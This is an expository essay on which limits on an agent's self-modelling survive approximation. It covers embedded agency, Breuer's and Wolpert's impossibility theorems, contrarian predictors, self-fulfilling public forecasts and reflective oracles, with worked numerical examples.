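# Which limits on self-modelling survive approximation and abstraction

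## What a self-model is and which limits are in dispute

A self-model is the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent itself. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. Any agent that plans can use a self-model, because what happens tomorrow depends partly on what the agent does tomorrow. Logicians, physicists, philosophers and game theorists have each given reasons why no agent can model itself perfectly, but they have different failures in mind. Some mean that an agent cannot record its own physical state, others that it cannot foresee its own choice or always tell how it feels. Most of these results are exact, in that they rule out complete and error-free self-knowledge, which no real agent has ever had. The more important question is how much of each result still applies to an agent whose self-knowledge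 is incomplete or partly wrong.

### Agents inside their worlds

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

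Emmy, their other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant give four traits of such agents. They lack well-defined input and output channels; they are smaller than their environment, so they cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it; they can reason about themselves and improve themselves; and they are made of the same sort of parts as their environment. These traits are connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs end.

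The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it considers, and its model of the world cannot include a self-model.

### State and policy

A state self-model describes an agent's physical or computational state. A policy self-model describes how the agent acts given what it has seen, whatever its internal state. For example, suppose a thermostat program starts with the heating off, turns it on when the room falls below 19 degrees, turns it off when the room rises above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The program would have a state self-model if it carried a list of what its memory holds right now, such as a latest reading of 19.6, a heating flag set to 1 and a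 counter at 4,112. It would have a policy self-model if it carried the rule about 19 and 21 degrees, which gives its action after any series of readings.

A thermostat's policy does not determine its full state, because a second manufacturer could arrange the memory differently and sell a thermostat with the same policy. The policy can be stated in one sentence however much memory the chip has. A full description of the state, together with the program's text, does determine the next action, but someone still has to work out what that action is. That is trivial for a thermostat but may not be for an agent that deliberates, because its policy is the result of deliberation that may include the agent's predictions about itself.

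Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of learning agents on policy self-models. Their agents predict their own actions and what they will perceive, but need not keep track of their memory cells. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a "universe", meaning the environment together with the agent's own policy. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself in the same way as it is uncertain about its environment, and it learns about both from experience.

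### Four exact limits

A part cannot encode every detail of the whole. Take a world of three switches, each up or down, and an agent that consists of two of them. The world has eight possible states and the agent has four, so each state of the agent goes with two states of the world that the agent cannot tell apart. Breuer (1995) proved generally, in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by noting that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion essay by Demski and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a fully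 detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent and so could not fit inside its head.

This limit concerns complete descriptions of the present state and does not rule out compressed ones. MIRI notes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the starting conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) proves that, assuming computers can in principle simulate any physical process, a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe. This is consistent with Breuer's result because a simulation can compute a history from a compact starting description at its own pace, whereas Breuer's observer must represent each possible present state of the whole differently.

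A predictor cannot be right about a contrarian device, which is a system that receives a prediction of its behaviour and does something else. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. A short deterministic program can do this. More knowledge of the past or more computing power would not help the predictor, because the box acts after the prediction arrives and in response to it. Speed would matter in an older version by the philosopher Michael Scriven, whose device does not receive the prediction and has to recompute it for itself. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves related theorems about anything that answers questions about the universe containing it, and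 they hold even if that universe is finite and free of chaos.

The limit applies only where a prediction reaches the system it is about. A prediction that the box never receives can be right about the box. Self-prediction is the natural case where the limit applies, because an agent that consults a forecast of its own choice before choosing, and is disposed to defy it, is both predictor and box. Such an agent lacks a fixed point, which is a prediction that is still true after it has affected what it predicts. A forecast that the shops will run out of flour can be a fixed point if it leads enough people to buy flour. A box that followed the prediction would have two fixed points, red and green, but Ismael's box has none because it does the opposite of what is predicted.

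Some processes cannot be predicted faster than they run, unlike a counter that goes up by three every second, where one multiplication gives the value a million seconds from now. The candidates come mostly from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together by a fixed rule, each according to its neighbours. A process is usually called computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after *n* steps is to run all *n* steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, find this definition too strict, because a program could pass through slightly different intermediate results, convert the last one into the right answer, and count as a counterexample without saving any work. Their revised definition allows for such nearby paths, and they prove that if a process meets it, no program can compute the outcome faster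 than simulation does. "Faster" must refer to how the running time grows with *n*, because a running time can always be cut by a constant factor, and for any single outcome the quickest program just prints it.

It is much less certain which processes meet the definition. Stephen Wolfram conjectures that most systems are irreducible, but *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reports that even two favourite examples still lacked a rigorous demonstration. These are the automaton known as Rule 110 and Langton's ant, a marker that wanders over a grid and recolours the squares it visits. Zwirn and Delahaye have a firmer result about universal machines, which can run any program. Some tasks can be done in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*², so no general method can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*, though particular programs may still have shortcuts. If an agent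 reaches a decision through a long calculation with no shortcut, it cannot learn the decision early by modelling itself, because running the self-model would take at least as long as deciding.

A system cannot perfectly tell apart similar states of itself. Suppose the thermostat's sensor can be wrong by half a degree either way. A reading of 19.4 then establishes that the room is below 20, but a reading of 19.8 does not. Timothy Williamson argues that people stand in much the same relation to their own feelings. In his example, as restated in Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* (2013), a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold. Suppose that some millisecond is the last at which she does. Her condition then is almost exactly what it is a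 millisecond later, when she no longer feels cold. Williamson concludes that at that last moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. Feeling cold would therefore not be luminous, meaning that a person can know it holds whenever it does. The argument assumes that knowledge requires a margin for error, so that what a person knows must also be true in cases too similar to tell apart. Srinivasan reports that most critics attack this premise. If the premise holds, more memory would not help the woman, and a finer sense of temperature would shorten the period of doubt but not eliminate it.

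A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s shows that a program can contain its own complete text. Demski and Garrabrant use quining, the technique for writing such programs, to write an agent and a universe whose programs refer to each other. The limits on self-modelling therefore concern what the code will do and the state of whatever is running it, rather than access to the code itself.

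### Asking for less

An agent can lower its demands in several ways, and the limits do not respond to them alike.

- It can use probabilities. Suppose the box receives a probability *p* that it will flash green, and then flashes green with probability 1 − *p*. The forecast *p* = 1/2 is now a fixed point, though no definite forecast was. MIRI gives the familiar case of rock-paper-scissors, where two players who could each foresee the other's move would be caught in a paradox, and where playing each move a third of the time gets them out of it. Reflective oracles, idealised sources of answers about programs that can consult the same source, also rely on randomness at the points where a definite answer would refute itself.
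- It can tolerate small errors, such as a forecast that is off by a degree, or a strategy that earns slightly less than the best one available.
- It can use coarse-graining, which means replacing detailed states by groups of states and following only the groups. A person who expects to be hungry by one o'clock has grouped together an enormous number of bodily states.
- It can make do with a partial or delayed self-model, one that covers some of its parts or describes the agent as it was a moment ago. A log of yesterday's memory contents can be complete if there is somewhere else to store it.
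- It can drop the state self-model altogether and model its policy.

Probabilities help a learning agent only if it considers the right possibilities from the start. The usual condition is a grain of truth, which means that the agent's prior (its probabilities before any evidence comes in) must give more than zero probability to the strategies actually played. Even a tiny probability is enough. Suppose the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1/1024, and predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The agent's total score then falls at most ten bits below that of the true hypothesis, however long the agent goes on. If the prior probability is zero, there is no such bound, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues, who take the term from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, rely on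 the same condition to guarantee that an agent's predictions converge to the truth.

When an agent studies something simpler than itself, assuming a grain of truth may be unrealistic but is usually consistent. A grain of truth is harder to obtain among agents that model one another. If two players each believe that the other repeats a fixed cycle of moves, but both in fact adjust to what they see, then neither prior includes a player who learns, and both are wrong about the other from the start. Widening the priors to include learners means including players whose own priors are just as wide, and MIRI warns that in games the grain-of-truth assumption may then contradict itself.

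A limit survives a relaxation if it still holds, perhaps in a quantitative form, after the agent lowers its demand in that way. In the three-switch example, suppose all eight states are equally likely and the agent guesses the one switch that is not part of it. It names the full state of the world correctly half the time and can do no better, so the limit survives the move from certainty to guessing, with an error rate of one half. Now suppose the agent only has to say whether most of the switches are up. It knows the answer when its own two switches agree, which happens half the time, and has to guess when they differ, so it is right three times in four. The limit survives this coarse-graining in a weaker form. It disappears if a wire ties the third switch to one of the agent's own, because then only four states of the world are possible and the agent's state determines which one is actual.

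Whether a limit survives therefore depends on the relaxation and on how the agent is connected to its world. Tolerating small errors doesn't help with the red and green box, because an answer there can only be right or wrong. It may help a lot when an agent has to forecast its own spending to the nearest hundred dollars, provided that reading the forecast changes its spending by less than a hundred dollars. This holds even if the agent tends to act against its forecasts.

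## The view that the limits come from being part of the world

One explanation of why self-modelling fails is that an agent's record of the world is itself part of the world. An agent that tries to describe everything must therefore also describe its own record, and some of those descriptions cannot be right. This explanation assumes very little physics, so it applies whether or not the world is chaotic or quantum mechanical, and however fast the agent computes. Breuer defends a version for agents that measure the present state of the world, and Wolpert defends one for agents that answer questions about it. Wolpert also works out part of what happens when the answers only have to be probably right, and the view is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

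### What a part can register

Suppose an observer measures a system that includes the observer. Anything the observer learns must be recorded in its own physical state, for example in the position of a pointer or the activity of a brain. Every state of the whole system determines a state of the observer, and physicists call this step from whole to part a restriction. If two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer cannot tell from anything it has registered which of them is actual. Such a pair exists if anything else in the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same. This is the core of Breuer's theorem. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) attributes the problem to the inference map, the step back from part to whole, which can lead from one state of the observer to several states of the system.

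For finite systems, counting states gives the same result, but the argument does not depend on counting. Suppose the state of the world is a pair of real numbers and the state of the observer is the first number. There are as many real numbers as pairs of real numbers, so the observer has as many possible states as the world. It still cannot distinguish (3, 5) from (3, 6), because it is in state 3 in both cases.

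In the quantum case, the restriction is the observer's reduced state, which gives the statistics of every measurement on the observer alone. Many joint states have the same reduced state and differ only in how the observer is correlated with things outside it. Breuer concludes that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system, meaning the strong quantum correlations that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described in 1935. This part of the argument needs an extra premise. According to *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), Breuer assumed, by analogy with statistical ensembles, that reduced states are also the right restrictions for individual entangled systems.

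The theorem does not rule out measurements that have the same outcome for all states with the same restriction. A thermometer in a room that has settled to an even temperature is part of the room, yet its reading gives the temperature of the whole room, thermometer included, to the nearest degree. Even where no physical law ties the parts together, Breuer's limit can have a negligible effect on estimates of averages in a large system, although it leaves the observer almost no chance of identifying the exact state. Suppose there are a million independent switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and an observer consists of half of them. Its chance of guessing the full state is one in 2 to the power 500,000. But if it assumes that half of the other switches are up, its estimate of the overall share that are up will be within a tenth of a percentage point of the true figure more than 99%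 of the time.

Breuer's theorem also does not stop an observer from knowing its own state, as opposed to the state of the larger system, because two different states of the observer never have the same restriction. Aerts's *Undecidable classical properties of observers* closes part of this gap. Aerts treats the observer as a system that is ready to test a given property when it is in certain states. A perfect test must give the right result whatever state the observed system is in. Without that requirement, an observer that always answers "yes" could pass as perfect about half the time. Aerts then uses a diagonal argument, which proves that no method covers every case by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the method predicts. In outline, the argument uses the property an observer has if testing itself in its present state would give the result "no". If an observer ready to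 test for this property tested itself, it would have to get "yes" exactly when it gets "no". Since this is a single yes-or-no property, making the self-description coarser does not automatically avoid the contradiction.

### Answers that are facts about the world

Wolpert starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, which normally includes the question it has to answer. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and must take each value in at least one history. Let Γ be a quantity that depends on the history. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees a right answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In every history with that setup, *Y* is then +1 if Γ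 equals γ and −1 if it does not.

For a weather forecaster, Γ might be the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon, *X* the forecaster's setup (the instruments and the question asked), and *Y* the answer given at eleven. The forecaster infers the state of the sky if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" The definition does not depend on the order of events, so it also covers observation and memory. Wolpert shows that it covers control as well.

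Wolpert's two main theorems are named after Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows every position and force and so can predict the whole future. According to the first demon theorem, every device fails to infer some quantity. One such quantity is the device's own conclusion *Y*, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is your conclusion no?" The right answer is yes if *Y* is −1 and no if *Y* is +1, so the setup would have to guarantee that *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible for either value.

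Wolpert gives a version of this question about the future of the physical universe, which makes it look less like a trick. The laws of physics carry all the states the universe could be in at eleven o'clock with the demon thinking "yes" forward to a set of states at noon. At ten o'clock, we ask the demon whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If the demon answers yes at eleven, the universe will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, and the laws never merge two histories into one, the universe will be outside the set, so the answer is wrong again. Waiting until the afternoon to answer a question about that morning doesn't help, because the proof never uses the order of events. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, points out that the demon fails even if its program contains the right answer from the start, because what counts is the conclusion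 it reaches after reading the output. A committee of demons also fails, because the committee and its chair together make up one device, to which the theorem applies.

The second demon theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If one device, Alice, can infer the conclusion of another, Bob, she has a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?", and in that setup her answer always equals his. If Bob can infer Alice's conclusion, he has a setup for "Is Alice's answer no?", and in that setup his answer is always the opposite of hers. If they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

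Wolpert also gives a version with a grid of particle pairs, each with a purple and a yellow particle whose spin points up or down. The purple device chooses a row and answers with the purple spin, and the yellow device chooses a column and answers with the yellow spin. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the two spins must match in every pair of one row and differ in every pair of another. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the same must be true of two columns. But a row of matches would cross a column of differences at a pair whose spins would have to both match and differ, so at most one of the devices can infer the other.

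One-way inference remains possible, though in a group of mutually distinguishable devices at most one can infer all the others. Mutual inference is also possible if the devices are not distinguishable. For example, suppose Alice and Bob always face the same question about each other. They can infer each other's answers if their own answers match whenever the question is "Is the other's answer yes?" and differ whenever it is "Is the other's answer no?"

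These proofs are the strongest argument that the limits come from being part of the world. They would hold even for a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve, in a universe with no limit on the speed of signals. They require the device's answer to be a function of the history, so that questions about the world can include questions about the answer, but they do not require the device to be able to refer to itself. An intellect outside the universe would not have this problem, because its answers would not be among the things it had to predict. Wolpert accordingly says the crucial property behind the results is that the device is embodied in the universe about which it makes inferences.

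### When answers need only be probably right

Both theorems are about guaranteed correct answers. To study devices without that guarantee, Wolpert puts a probability distribution over the histories and scores an answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A device that is always right has an expected score of 1, and one that guesses by tossing a coin has an expected score of 0. The device's covariance accuracy is the average, over all questions about Γ, of the highest expected score that any setup gives it on each question. The highest expected score for one question is the maximum over *x* of E[*Y* · *f*(Γ) | *X* = *x*], where *f*(Γ) is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. If every history has some chance of occurring, an accuracy of 1 is equivalent to inference in the original sense.

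Whatever a device answers when asked about its own conclusion, it is right on "Is your conclusion yes?", which scores +1, and wrong on "Is your conclusion no?", which scores −1. Its accuracy is therefore 0, for any distribution and any number of setups. This is the lowest accuracy possible for a quantity with two values. The two questions about such a quantity have opposite right answers, so a device's scores cancel if it uses one setup for both, and choosing the best setup for each question cannot lower its accuracy.

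The device is perfect on one question and always wrong on the other, which the average hides. Wolpert mentions a stricter measure that uses the worst score instead of the average, and by that measure the device scores −1. A little noise makes the scores less extreme but doesn't change the average. If the device has to predict a lamp that copies its conclusion correctly nine times in ten, whatever the setup, it scores +0.8 and −0.8 on the two questions, and its accuracy is still 0. The first demon theorem therefore holds almost unchanged when certainty is replaced by probability.

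The second demon theorem does not survive approximation. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices whose accuracies about each other can be arbitrarily close to 1. The example has sixteen histories and two parameters, *a* and *b*, with *a* = (1 − 6*b*)/2. If *b* is 0.01, then *a* is 0.47, and the histories fall into four groups.

| Question for Alice | Question for Bob | Probability | Their answers | Who is right |
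|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer yes? | 0.94 | agree | both |
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer no? | 0.02 | differ | Bob |
| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer yes? | 0.02 | differ | Alice |
| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer no? | 0.02 | differ | both |

Every combination of setups can occur, so the devices are distinguishable. When Alice's question is whether Bob's answer is yes, she is right with probability 0.94/0.96 and her expected score is about 0.96. On the other question she is always right and scores 1. Her accuracy is the average of these two scores, *a*/(*a* + *b*), or about 0.98, and by symmetry so is Bob's. The contradiction in the exact theorem came from histories in which one device has to match the other while the other has to differ from it. Such histories still exist here, and one device is wrong in each of them, but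 their total probability is only 0.04.

Clashes are rare partly because the setups are correlated. If Alice has the question about a "no", the chance that Bob has it too is 50%, compared with about 2% otherwise. But even without this correlation, lopsided weights are enough to make the second theorem nearly irrelevant in practice. If the setups were independent and each device still had the question about a "yes" 96% of the time, then with the same pattern of agreement and disagreement, the probability of a clash would be about 0.08 and both accuracies would be 0.96.

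Wolpert recovers a strong limit by ruling out both escapes. Suppose each device has two equally likely setups, and the two devices' setups are independent. Then the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. To see why, suppose each device has one setup for each question and scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, so its accuracy is its average score. The tasks clash half the time, and in a clash exactly one device is right, so their scores add up to 0. When there is no clash, both can be right, so their scores add up to at most 2. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most 1, which means their product is at most 1/4. If each device has an accuracy of 1/2, each is right three times in four. If one device has an accuracy of 1, the other can do no better than chance.

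Wolpert notes that this bound on a product resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the theory of inference devices has no measure of distance or time. The figure of 1/4 depends on each device having two setups, so it is not a constant of nature. If each device instead had ten equally likely setups, independent of the other's, it would still need only one of them for each question about the other. When in one of these setups, it would meet the setup that clashes with it one time in ten. If each device were right in half of the clashes and in every other case that counts, both would reach an accuracy of 0.9. How much of the second theorem survives depends on how often two agents face incompatible tasks. Impossibility results for learners in games also concern agents that predict one another, but there each agent's predictions affect what the others do later.

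Probabilities also weaken one of Wolpert's positive results. A device strongly infers another if it can put the other device into any of its setups and still be sure of answering either question about the other's conclusion. When inference is certain, the stronger device can infer everything the weaker one can. When the weaker device is only almost perfect, its accuracy about some quantity can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the stronger device's is 0. This happens when the histories in which the stronger device controls the weaker one are the rare histories in which the weaker one does badly. An agent with a flawless working model of a good forecaster might therefore learn nothing useful by running it under artificial conditions.

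### How much depends on the definition

Wolpert's definition counts every right answer a device gives, including accidental ones. One of his examples has three histories. The quantity Γ equals 1 in the first two and 2 in the third. One setup occurs in the first history, where the device answers yes, and in the third, where it answers no, so this setup guarantees a right answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?" The other setup occurs only in the second history, so under this setup Γ is always 1 and the device always answers no. That counts as a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?", even if the device was working on some other question.

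Counting answers that are right by accident makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because a device that cannot be right in every case even by accident cannot be right in every case through knowledge either. The theorems still hold if one adds any or all of the requirements Wolpert lists, such as that the device know what question it is answering. High accuracies, however, may not remain possible under these added requirements. Alice and Bob could reach 0.98 because each knows how the other reasons, or because some common cause nearly always gives them the same answer. The example shows that the second theorem puts no useful bound on mutual prediction in general, but it leaves open whether two real agents could gain that much knowledge of each other.

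Wolpert's definition also allows a coarser question to be harder than a finer one, which cannot happen in Breuer's setting. A device may have a setup for "Is Γ equal to 1?" and another for "Is Γ equal to 2?" but none for "Is Γ equal to 1 or 2?" The quantity that the first demon theorem shows a device cannot infer has only two values, so it is already as coarse as a quantity can be. Whether this limit matters for everyday descriptions depends on what happens to the device's answer. If a lamp displays the answer until noon, a coarse description of the room at noon includes it. If the only trace of the answer is in the motions of air molecules, the set of noon states that the demon has to identify still exists, but forecasts of the weather or anything else people care about need not include it.

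A more serious objection is that the first theorem depends on one question, chosen to fit the device. Wolpert concedes that the limits, though unavoidable, are often irrelevant, because people want answers to particular questions, not all possible ones. He also proves that in a universe with countably many histories, for any quantity with at least three values, some device can infer it, although the device in his proof is right mostly by accident. Critics of contrarian devices similarly object to cases built to defeat a predictor. The objection applies less to the second theorem, which rules out a whole class of quantities for each device, namely the conclusions of all distinguishable devices that can infer that device.

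Another of Wolpert's results does not depend on a specially chosen question. Suppose a device's conclusion consists of a question and an answer, and the device has a repertoire of *n* questions, each of which it might answer either way. There are then 2*n* possible combinations. To examine its own conclusions completely, the device would need a separate question for each combination, of the form "Am I asking this and answering that?" It has only *n* questions, so it cannot ask at least half of the ones it needs, whether or not it could answer them correctly. The result applies to any finite repertoire and, like Breuer's, it limits complete self-description. The device could still have questions about its answer alone, which would take up only two places in the repertoire.

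Being part of the world therefore guarantees that some questions an agent could ask about itself have no reliable answer, but not that it will ever need to ask them. Wolpert rejects Donald MacKay's broader claim, made in 1960, that a prediction of a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. He argues that control engineering refutes this. Bellman's equations, a standard method for planning a series of actions, work backwards from the last step so that each choice allows for the choices that follow it. A controller that plans this way can predict its own later actions, use those predictions to decide what to do now, and still be right.

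## The view that a consistent self-prediction usually exists

A prediction that affects its own outcome can still come true if the predictor picks one that brings about exactly what it predicts. Economists worked this out a few years before MacKay made his claim. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that no authoritative economic forecast could be valid, because people would act on it and change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, reached the opposite conclusion about prices, and Herbert Simon did the same for elections that year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them, and then looked for conditions under which a public prediction would still be correct.

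### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share *x* of the vote. Some of the candidate's supporters stay at home if victory looks safe, so the actual share is 0.7 − 0.4*x*. A forecast of 0.7 leads to a result of 0.42, and a forecast of 0.42 leads to a result of 0.532. But a forecast of 0.5 leads to a result of 0.5, so it is correct even though voters react to it.

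Simon's proof that such a forecast exists works for any continuous reaction. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve of results starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because no share is below 0, and ends on the right edge at or below it, because no share is above 1. Since the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, if *R* is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, then *R*(*x*) = *x* for some *x*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many forecasts at once, such as the prices of a hundred goods that affect one another. The proof also requires the quantity to be bounded. If a quantity with no upper limit always came out one unit above the forecast, no forecast of it would be correct.

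The theorem does not provide a way to find the correct forecast. One could repeatedly replace the forecast with the result it would cause, as a predictor does in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. In the election this gives 0.7, 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and so on, approaching 0.5. But if each extra point in a forecast near 0.5 lowered the candidate's result by two points, every revision would double the error, even though 0.5 would still be correct. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the right one.

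A correct forecast may also fail to exist in richer models, such as markets in which traders are uncertain. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that such markets may have no statistically correct public prediction, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Jumps and whole numbers

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but that some critics, such as Henshel, think society rarely reacts continuously. Suppose voters care only whether the forecast gives the candidate at least half the vote. The candidate gets 0.6 after any forecast below 0.5, and 0.4 after any forecast of 0.5 or more. No forecast is then correct, because the curve jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it.

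There is a fixed point again if the voters can respond to a forecast of exactly 0.5 with any mixture of the two reactions. If they produce a result of 0.6 half the time and 0.4 half the time, the average is 0.5, which matches the forecast. In the picture, allowing mixtures fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal.

The forecaster can also supply the randomness. If the pollster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.499 or 0.5, the average result is 0.5 and the average forecast is 0.4995. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a general result of this kind for reactions that may jump at any forecast. Perdomo judges a forecaster by a collection of tests. Each test weights the cases, and the weights may depend on the forecast and on what the forecaster knew. The forecaster passes if the weighted average of result minus forecast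 is close to zero. Passing the test with equal weights gives the guarantee studied in the 1954 papers. Perdomo shows that a randomising forecaster can pass many other tests as well, and can learn to do so efficiently from past cases.

The choice of tests matters a lot when the reaction jumps. After a forecast of 0.5 the result is 0.4, and after a forecast of 0.499 it is 0.6, so the pollster is wrong by about 0.1 every time. The two errors cancel in any test that gives nearly equal forecasts nearly equal weights, but not in a test restricted to the days when the pollster published 0.5. Randomising therefore makes the forecasts right on average but does not make any single forecast accurate.

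Another objection is that Simon's proof should not have used continuous variables. Aubert (1984) argued this in *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, on the grounds that an electorate has a whole number of people and so cannot produce every vote share between 0 and 1. He suspected more generally that social scientists were imitating physics because of the prestige mathematics had there. He also held that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible, and that the proof was redundant because everyone knew that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

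Aubert was right that an exactly correct forecast may not exist. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and a forecast share of *x* leads to an actual share of 0.7 − 0.4*x*, rounded to the nearest whole vote. A forecast of 500 votes leads to 501, a forecast of 501 leads to 500, and every other forecast has a larger error. (With 1,000 voters, a forecast of 500 is correct.) But the best forecasts are wrong by only one vote, which is a good defence of the theorem. More generally, if adding one vote to the forecast never moves the result by more than *J* votes, some forecast is wrong by at most (*J* + 1)/2 votes. This is because, as the forecast rises one vote at a time from zero to the number of voters, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and changes by at most *J* + 1 at each step. Simon replied to Aubert and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate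 public prediction* (1997).

This defence works for large groups that react gradually, but fails for a single agent with a single choice. In a 1998 letter, the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems like choices. He mentioned that Steven Durlauf, a reviewer of his book, thought the objection missed the point. It does miss the point for an electorate of a thousand, but it holds for an electorate of one, where an error of one vote is as large as an error can be. Ismael's red and green box is like an electorate of one, and so is the program in *Fixed points and free will* that takes in a bit and prints the opposite one. A single agent is guaranteed a fixed point only if the forecast is about the probability of each choice and something fills the gaps where the agent's reaction jumps.

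### An oracle for programs that consult it

Reflective oracles fill those gaps for any program. They address a problem that arises when programs try to predict one another. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. If two programs have each other's code and each runs the other's to predict its pick, neither ever finishes. If they could foresee each other's picks, they would face the same paradox as in rock-paper-scissors. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would not help, because its answers do not cover programs that consult it.

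Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. A query is a pair (*M*, *p*). *M* is a program that is certain to stop (strictly, stops with probability 1) and to output 0 or 1, and *p* is a fraction between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and may submit queries of its own. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

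- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability. Each call uses fresh randomness, so two calls with the same query can then return different answers.

The definition can be satisfied even for a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let *L* be the program that submits the query (*L*, 1/2) and outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that *L* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* were less than 1/2, *L* would output 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would require *r* to be 1. If *r* were more than 1/2, *L* would output 1 less than half the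 time, and the second condition would require *r* to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *r* must be 1/2. *L* then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which puts the query on the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with these probabilities. The same argument works for other thresholds. If a program *M* submits the query (*M*, 0.3) and does the opposite of the answer, it must output 1 exactly 30% of the time, so the oracle must answer 1 in 70% of calls.

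### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Their proof uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem. Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to reactions that return a set of permitted values instead of a single value, so a fixed point is a candidate that belongs to its own set of permitted values. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

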